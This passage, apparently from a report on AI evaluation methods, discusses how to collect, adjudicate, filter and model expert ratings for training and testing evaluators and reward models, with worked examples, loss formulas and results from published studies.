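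Finer labels made a clearer difference. With five levels of preference instead of two, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for the smaller model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the larger. However, the simulated labels were correct on average by design, while real experts may differ in what they mean by "slightly better" and "better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This gives the label a definite meaning, but experts must then predict other people's opinions as well as give their own.

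Written reasons did not improve training in HelpSteer2-Preference. A model that learned to write the raters' justifications before giving a verdict scored 88.1%, while the same kind of model trained on the verdicts alone scored 90.0%. Ye and Benton, however, found that a model learned far more from an AI expert's detailed assessments than from its scores. The HelpSteer2 justifications were short, free-form comments on about 6,600 general tasks, so the level of detail may explain the difference. Even brief reasons can help the people running a project notice when a rater has misread a response.

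### More items or more raters per item

A budget of 3,000 ratings could cover 3,000 items once or 300 items ten times. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used a simulation in *Forest vs Tree* to find which split best shows that one model is better than another. They fitted it to five sets of labels from real people, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. Simulated model A answers exactly as the human population would. In the results below, model B's answers blend 70% human-like behaviour with 30% noise. The researchers checked whether a statistical test would detect that A was better, using budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item.

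The answer depended on how they scored the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common label for each item with the raters' most common label. Total variation compares the full spread of labels, so it distinguishes a 90–10 split from a 60–40 split. The table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the difference, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
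|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's summary of the work, recommends more items when the goal is to match the majority and more raters when the range of opinion matters. Korn and Welty add that the usual one to five raters are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well between items and raters. But for accuracy, one or two raters were mostly best in the simulation, so a panel of five can also be too large.

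Few projects could find enough specialists for the large panels in the last column, and panels that size leave very few items to rate. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 140 raters per item covers seven items, and 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers one. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B is equally noisy on every item. A real medical system might be excellent on most subjects but dangerous on drug interactions, and a set of seven questions could easily include none on that subject.

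The simulation also treats every rating as independent, although real raters label many items each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings instead. In the data on toxic comments, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored this and 2,500 when they kept the batches together, because an unusually strict person affects a whole batch, so errors average out more slowly.

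These results are about testing, and none of the studies trained an evaluator. For training, a simple calculation favours more items. Suppose a developer can afford $B$ ratings and collects $K$ per item, which gives $B/K$ items. Each target differs from the evaluator's best possible prediction partly because of real quality differences that the evaluator can't detect, with variance $u^2$, and partly because of rating noise, with variance $e^2/K$. In linear regression, the extra error from having limited data is roughly proportional to

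$$\frac{u^2+e^2/K}{B/K}=\frac{Ku^2+e^2}{B}$$

This error never falls as $K$ rises. If single-rater reliability is 0.27, as it was for the psychiatrists, and the evaluator can predict half of the true variation in quality, three raters per item produce about 31% more of this error than one rater, and ten produce 2.4 times as much. If reliability were 0.80, three raters would produce 2.3 times as much as one. Repeat ratings are therefore most wasteful where experts agree.

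The calculation is only a rough guide for large language models, which can memorise individual labels. It also assumes independent errors, so the developer must assign experts to items at random. If every item has just one rating, the developer cannot estimate reliability or compare the experts' severity. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most training items, and several for a random subset of them and for every test item.

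A team can also choose what to rate next as results come in, for example by concentrating on the best-performing systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) warns that raters who see better and better outputs may change their standards. Anchor items in every phase would help detect this.

### Discussing disagreements

In adjudication, experts rate separately, then resolve their disagreements by discussion or by asking another expert to decide. In a well-known 2018 medical AI study by Krause and colleagues, specialists graded images of the retina for diabetic eye disease and discussed the disputed ones until they reached a consensus. Adjudication suits this kind of task because a tiny lesion is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone points it out.

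Many judgements of quality are harder to confirm. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had three experts score summaries in two rounds. When two experts' scores were more than two points apart, the expert with the outlying score looked at the summary again if the other two were within a point of each other. Otherwise, all three did. They could see everyone's first scores, and they discussed some contested cases. The experts' alpha was 0.41 after the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 after the second. Agreement remained uneven, and Narayanan calculates a final alpha of 0.55 for coherence but only 0.40 for relevance.

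The experts may have corrected real mistakes, such as missing a factual error, or they may have changed their ratings just to reach agreement. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical. But the rule put most of the pressure on the expert in the minority, who might have been the only one to notice a problem.

The raters for SUMMEVAL-OP, a similar dataset of product-review summaries, went further. According to *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), they discussed every score that differed by two points or more until all three raters were within one point of each other. This rule guarantees high agreement even if the scores don't improve.

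Two hypothetical raters who pick scores from 1 to 5 at random, without reading anything, illustrate how strong this effect can be. When their scores are too far apart, both raters move toward the midpoint, so a 1 and a 5 both become 3, and a 1 and a 4 become 2 and 3.

| Gaps that the raters settle | Alpha |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Three points or more | 0.47 |
| Two points or more | 0.79 |

SummEval's experts did read the summaries and partly agreed before discussion, so their final scores mean much more than these. But a rise in alpha after discussion is weak evidence that the ratings improved.

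Ratings from a fresh panel that hasn't seen any of the scores would be better evidence, provided the team compares averages rather than individual scores. One expert's revised score will tend to move closer to the fresh panel's even if the expert merely conformed, because the average of several opinions is more reliable than one. Suppose three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 1. If they compromise on 4, 4 and 3, their average stays at 3.7 and the discussion has added nothing. If the third expert shows the others a serious error and all three settle on 1, the average falls to 1. The fresh panel's ratings can then support or contradict the change, unless the new experts overlook the same error.

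*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came close to running this test. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers independently scored each set of three, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the post-discussion preferences of the other pair.

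| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise it, and the filter alone raised it to 59%. The remaining nine points could easily be chance, since there were only 76 confident comparisons before discussion and 65 after, which gives a margin of error of at least 16 points on that difference.

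The recorded discussions suggest why talking helped so little. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 20% the text was confusing, its fit to the prompt was unclear, or someone didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix most of these problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. If one researcher gives way on such a question, the scores will agree without any mistake having been corrected.

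### Keeping only the clear cases

Baig and colleagues then turned these ratings into a benchmark that tests whether AI models can predict researchers' preferences. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement with other researchers from 68% to 83% for proposals written for the same prompt, and from 64% to 79% for proposals written for different prompts. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the other rules. The final benchmark has 92 of the 9,045 pairs that the 135 proposals could form.

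Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers agreed with the chosen preference 77% of the time. For each proposal in a pair, they took a score from someone who had not discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, so differences in how harshly they scored probably lowered the figure. Agreement was 83% where one other person had scored both proposals, but that was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

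These figures are more informative than agreement among the raters whose ratings decided what to keep. Suppose three raters flip coins to answer yes or no, and a team keeps only the unanimous items. A quarter of the items will remain, with perfect agreement on them. The rise in kappa after filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference is partly due to this kind of selection. In TASTE, the people who checked the labels played no part in deciding which pairs to keep.

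Of the models that Baig and colleagues had tested by August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The others ranged down to about 41%, all within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts. If the 60% and 69% figures come from the same setup, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. The likely reason is that models overrated proposals that answered the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the prompt, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

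A clean benchmark leaves out the contested cases. The 77% figure comes from 92 unusually clear pairs, while agreement on the unfiltered comparisons was no better than guessing, so 77% greatly overstates the reliability of researchers' judgements of proposals.

The same problem affects an evaluator's score. Suppose an evaluator picks the proposal that most experts prefer in 90% of clear cases and 55% of contested ones. It scores 90% on a test filtered to clear cases, but if four-fifths of the cases in actual use are contested, its accuracy there is 62%. Filtering the training data can make this worse, because the evaluator then has no close calls from which to learn to give two responses similar scores.

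Filtering can also change the subject matter of a dataset. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, so a filter for agreement would remove more of those replies than replies about ADHD. Some contested items can be fixed. If the experts disagree because they lack a patient's history, the team can add the history and collect new ratings instead of dropping the case.

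A team that needs a clean set can still keep the contested items, with every expert's rating and any recorded reason for the dispute. It can then report the evaluator's results separately for clear and contested items. For contested items, checking whether the evaluator gives the two responses similar scores is more useful than checking whether it picks the one the experts narrowly preferred.

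## Training on the disagreement instead of a single score

A team that keeps every expert's rating can train an evaluator on all of them instead of merging them first. Suppose one expert gives output X a 5 and another gives it a 1, while both give output Y a 3. An evaluator trained on averages learns that X and Y are equally good, but a user might want to know that one expert thinks X is excellent and the other thinks it is terrible.

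### Information or carelessness

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that labels from many people show the range of reasonable interpretations of a text, and that searching for one true label discards this information. Their further claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus goes too far for expert work, since a whole panel can share a mistake. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more moderately that people giving their best judgement can differ because a text is ambiguous or because several answers are right. Plank treats this variation as different from errors such as lapses of attention, but says that telling the two apart is still an open problem.

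*Diverging Preferences* sorted disagreements about chatbot responses by cause and found that over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts, so they may not be the raters' actual reasons. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of students gives further reason for doubt. The same two students rated each item in two formats, but the size of their disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. If lasting differences of opinion had caused most of the disagreement, they should have disagreed about the same items both times.

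Having people rate the same items twice shows how much of their disagreement lasts. In the rating equation, the correlation between two people's ratings is the share of variance due to item quality. The correlation between one person's ratings on two dates is that share plus the share due to the person's stable reactions to particular items. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people judged some images again after five months. The correlation was 0.79 within a person and about 0.67 between people, so roughly 67% of the variance was shared, 12% was stable personal opinion and 21% was change between occasions. On these figures, only about a third of the disagreement was stable and would be worth teaching to an evaluator. However, the six were the most active raters and may have been unusually consistent.

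Having someone rate the same item again won't expose a mistake they make both times. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how pairs of sentences relate, explained each label, and later judged whether their own and their colleagues' explained labels were valid. Fewer items had several labels after people rejected some of their own, and fewer still after their colleagues had judged them too. A label that its author later rejects was probably a slip, but one that only colleagues reject may be a minority view. Qiu and colleagues also included pairs of identical responses to catch raters who weren't reading.

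Missing context is harder to detect. Two psychiatrists who imagine different patients may each repeat their own score when asked again, so their disagreement will look like a lasting difference of opinion. Using new raters doesn't solve this either. In one dataset in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), the same answer option had the lowest agreement in every repetition, which could mean that people differ or that the option confuses everyone. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new ratings with the option reworded or the missing facts supplied.

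### Soft labels

The simplest way to train on disagreement is to use the distribution of ratings as the target, known as a soft label. The evaluator predicts a probability for each possible score, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}\,\log q_\theta(k\mid x_i)$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the share of raters who gave item $i$ a score of $k$, and $q_\theta(k\mid x_i)$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to that score. For output X, the target puts 50% on a score of 1 and 50% on a score of 5. An evaluator that predicts exactly this has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. One that puts 90% on a score of 3 and 2.5% on each of the other scores has a loss of 3.69, although its average score matches the raters' average.

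The evaluator doesn't need to see all the ratings of an item at once. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws one rater's label at random on each pass through the data, which gives the same expected loss as using all the ratings together. By the same logic, an evaluator can still learn the distribution of ratings from a dataset with one randomly assigned expert per item, provided that it predicts probabilities and doesn't memorise individual labels. The information about disagreement is lost only when a team merges the ratings before training.

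Cross-entropy ignores the order of the scores. For output X, predicting an even split between 2 and 4 is closer to the truth than predicting 3, but cross-entropy scores them the same because neither gives any probability to the actual ratings. The Wasserstein distance measures how many points the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. It is 1 for the first prediction and 2 for the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used it to score a competition on predicting disagreement.

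*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels force a model to express false confidence about ambiguous items. The benefit of soft labels, which keep the full distribution of annotators' answers, seems to depend on ambiguity. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), researchers collected new labels for images and trained models on either the new majority label or the full distribution. On a dataset of ambiguous images, training on the distribution gave accuracy 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher than training on the majority label. This figure excludes the gain from correcting old labels, which is often confused with the benefit of soft labels. These were image recognition tasks, and ratings of professional work may behave differently.

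Contested items are also more useful when mixed with clear ones. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model. A set with a range of agreement levels produced the best model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement.

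### One output per expert

A soft label records how many experts gave each score but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the identities. Their model has a shared part, $h_\theta$, that turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small separate output, $f_r$, for each rater:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i}\sum_{r\in R_i}\ell\bigl(f_r(h_\theta(x_i)),\,y_{ir}\bigr)$$

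$R_i$ is the set of people who rated item $i$, $y_{ir}$ is rater $r$'s label, and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for one label. Missing ratings drop out of the sum. Every rating helps train the shared part, so predictions for a rater with few ratings benefit from everyone else's ratings.

The researchers tested the model on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. To compare it with a model trained on majority labels, they took a majority vote of its 18 outputs. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts the model finds.

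| Model | F1 against the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with one output per rater | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The gain over majority labels is small. The majority-label model also flagged far more posts, so a stricter cut-off might have closed some of the gap. On a second dataset with 82 raters, the shared model did better on only two of six emotions. That rose to four after the researchers removed 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels each, but the ranges of results still largely overlapped.

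The spread of the 18 outputs predicted which posts had divided the raters better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But a model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well as the spread, so a developer who only wants to flag contested items doesn't need to model individual raters.

In the competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues, the three best systems overall predicted each person's rating and then combined the predictions into a distribution. But on irony detection, one of the four tasks, a system that used no information about raters tied for first place in predicting the distribution. Individual raters' irony labels were also hard to predict. With 506 raters, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. The best result was an average error of 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for always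 giving the most frequent rating. It came from a paraphrase task in which the same four people rated every item, though the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations.

For systems based on large language models, a person's past ratings helped predict their new ratings much more than their age or gender did. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model ten of a person's earlier ratings and asked it to predict the next one. The approach came second overall and needs no separate output for each rater, which makes it attractive for experts who have rated few items.

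### Grouping experts by outlook

If several experts share an outlook, a developer can pool their ratings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or clashed, which is what shared outlooks would produce. Experts' backgrounds are a poor substitute for their ratings for identifying these groups. In *Who and What?* (2026), much of the variation seemed to come from individual reactions to particular items and not from rater characteristics alone.

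In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) computed Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both had rated, then grouped the raters with a standard clustering algorithm, using $1-\kappa$ as the distance. Each group had its own majority label and its own output in a shared model. On the 15 datasets where grouping was possible, this model's average F1 was 64, compared with 57 for one output per rater and 53 for overall majority labels.

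The comparison with majority labels probably overstates the advantage of grouping. On three of the 15 datasets, the majority-label model scored almost the same as if it had given every text the most common label. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, for example, 55% of texts are negative. Labeling every text negative would score 23.7, and the model scored 23.5. This looks like failed training rather than a weakness of majority labels. Without those three datasets, the advantage of grouping shrinks from 11 points to 6. The tests also measured how well the combined groups predicted the overall majority, so they don't show whether the model represented minority views accurately.

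Kappa also mixes differences in outlook with differences in severity. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, separate the two:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\Phi\bigl(\lambda_j\,\theta_{i,g(j)}-\gamma_j\bigr)$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if rater $j$ labels text $i$ as racist, and $\Phi$ converts any number into a probability. The rater's group is $g(j)$, and $\theta_{i,g(j)}$ is how racist the text is by that group's standard. The rater's threshold is $\gamma_j$, and $\lambda_j$ is how closely the rater follows the group. Unlike Dawid–Skene, the model doesn't assume that each text has one true label.

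Ten people each labelled the same 3,000 comments about immigration. The strictest called 1,575 of them racist, and the most lenient called 379 racist. The model found two groups, whose standards had a correlation of 0.60 and differed most over politically charged language. With only ten people, a group's standard may reflect the habits of a few individuals.

### What ordinary preference training does with a mixed panel

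A developer who ignores the groups still combines them somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparisons from a mixed population ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

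Suppose 60% of experts rank three responses F, G, H, and the other 40% rank them G, H, F.

| Response | Wins against F | Wins against G | Wins against H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| G | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| H | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model ranks G first, although most experts prefer F to G. Without H in the data, the model would rank F first. The ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which bad responses the developer included.

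The rule also gives experts a reason to misreport. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer H to G, G's average drops to 40% and F comes first. This matters if the raters have a stake in the outcome, as advocates of competing treatments do.

Comparisons also lose the strength of each preference. Suppose the 60% would give F a 4 and G a 3, while the 40% would give F a 1 and G a 3. F averages 2.8 and G averages 3. If the 60% gave F a 5 instead, F would average 3.4, but the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons. Training on scores with squared error recovers it, but only if a 4 means the same to everyone.

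### Reward models that predict a distribution

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model gives response $a$ an average $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

X and Y each win half of their comparisons with each other, so those comparisons can't reveal which one is controversial, but comparisons with other responses can. If both experts would give a third response a 2, Y always beats it and X beats it half the time. A model with one score per response can't fit all three results, but a model with a large $\sigma$ for X comes much closer.

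A second version predicts a probability for each of several score levels. The researchers tested it on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded refusing harmful requests. They didn't tell the model which goal applied to each comparison. They then checked how often it preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response |
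|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the model safer only when the researchers combined it with a cautious rule. The mixture was also artificial, with two opposed instructions, whereas experts usually interpret the same instructions differently.

*Diverging Preferences* used real disagreements between raters. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 further pairs. The last column shows the AUC for distinguishing pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed (random guessing gives 0.5).

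| Reward model | Picks the preferred response | Detects divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's label | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, 2023 loss | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, improved loss | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The improved loss accounts for ties and the strength of preferences and matched the ordinary model's accuracy. Predicting the probability of each score was the best way to detect pairs that divided raters, but its result of 0.648 is too low to rely on without human review.

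### Choosing between X and Y

A predicted distribution is useful only if a rule turns it into a choice.

| Rule | Output X (5 and 1) | Output Y (3 and 3) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Highest minimum | 1 | 3 | Y |
| Most experts giving at least 4 | 50% | 0% | X |

Now suppose an edit to X raises its lower score from 1 to 2. Its average becomes 3.5, so a user who wants the best average should choose X. A cautious user might subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation from the average. The standard deviation is 1.5 for X and 0 for Y, so X gets $3.5-1.5\lambda$ and Y gets 3, and this user should choose Y whenever $\lambda$ is above one third. An advertiser who will test dozens of slogans can reasonably follow the average, while a hospital sending advice to patients has good reason to be cautious.

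All these rules assume that both scores reflect careful judgment. If the low score came from a misreading, or the 5 from overlooking a dangerous dose, the team should correct that score before applying any rule.

### What it costs

Modelling individual experts takes many ratings from each one, and their time is expensive. The 186 HealthBench physicians made about 330 judgements each on average, or roughly ten for each of the 34 criteria. That is probably enough to estimate a physician's general severity but not to learn how that physician applies each criterion.

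If a fifth of a profession holds a minority view, a random panel of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a panel of ten has an 11% chance. Pooling many similar items helps, but the output for a small group is still trained on less data. In the Nigerian Pidgin data of Belay and colleagues, two groups labelled 9,736 and 8,208 of the training texts, and the third labelled only 1,266.

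Cautious rules are especially sensitive to errors. *Diverging Preferences* mentions a policy of refusing a request if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of safe responses, and their errors are independent, a panel of three will block 14% of safe responses and a panel of ten will block 40%. A team that uses such a rule should have someone recheck each objection.

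When an expert leaves, the output trained on their ratings stays fixed at the standards they last used, and a newcomer has no output. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in their test data had also appeared in training, so the competition provides little evidence about how these systems handle new raters. Group outputs should work better when staff change, because a newcomer can join a group after rating a modest number of shared items.

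### Someone still has to choose the rule

Using the evaluator to train another system requires one reward per response, so the developer must still combine the experts' predicted scores. If seven of the ten experts belong to one school and three to another, averaging over people gives the larger school 70% of the influence, while averaging over groups gives each school half. Taking the lowest group score gives every group something close to a veto. Even with a model that perfectly reproduced the psychiatrists' three outlooks, the developer would have to decide which one should prevail when they conflict.

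Postponing the choice still has advantages. A developer can change the rule without collecting new ratings, and outsiders can see what the rule is. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that one model could serve communities with different values by using different outputs. Letting users choose an outlook works well for matters of taste but poorly when the consequences fall on somebody else, as when a landlord chooses the standard for judging advice about evicting a tenant.

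### When one standard is better

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, say that how to treat disagreement should depend on the task. If people are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, their experience and beliefs legitimately affect the answer. Many safety and legal questions have elements of both. For example, experts may disagree about whether a dose limit is wise, but whether an answer exceeds it is a matter of fact.

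The strongest argument for a single standard is that some failures shouldn't be traded against other qualities. Suppose four of five doctors give a reply a 5, and the fifth gives it a 1 for omitting a dangerous drug interaction. Its average of 4.2 beats that of a safe reply that all five doctors give a 4. Training on the full distribution of ratings preserves the low rating, but a system that maximises the average will still learn to produce the dangerous reply. If a review confirms the interaction, the reply should fail regardless of how many doctors liked it.

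A legal requirement also has to mean the same thing for everyone it covers. Two people in identical situations shouldn't get different decisions because different experts rated the training examples. If a decision is wrong, the people affected need a stated reason they can challenge and someone with the authority to correct it, and a predicted split of 70 to 30 provides neither.

But a single standard can be consistently wrong. Kraus and Kroll describe a scheme that UCLA researchers designed for classifying television violence. The researchers concentrated on getting raters to agree and succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Keeping the original ratings makes such mistakes easier to find, because the experts who disagreed with the standard may have been right. A developer can use the adjudicated standard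 as a pass/fail test and apply a rule for combining expert opinions only to the responses that pass. The developer can also send cases with a wide predicted spread of ratings to the adjudicators.
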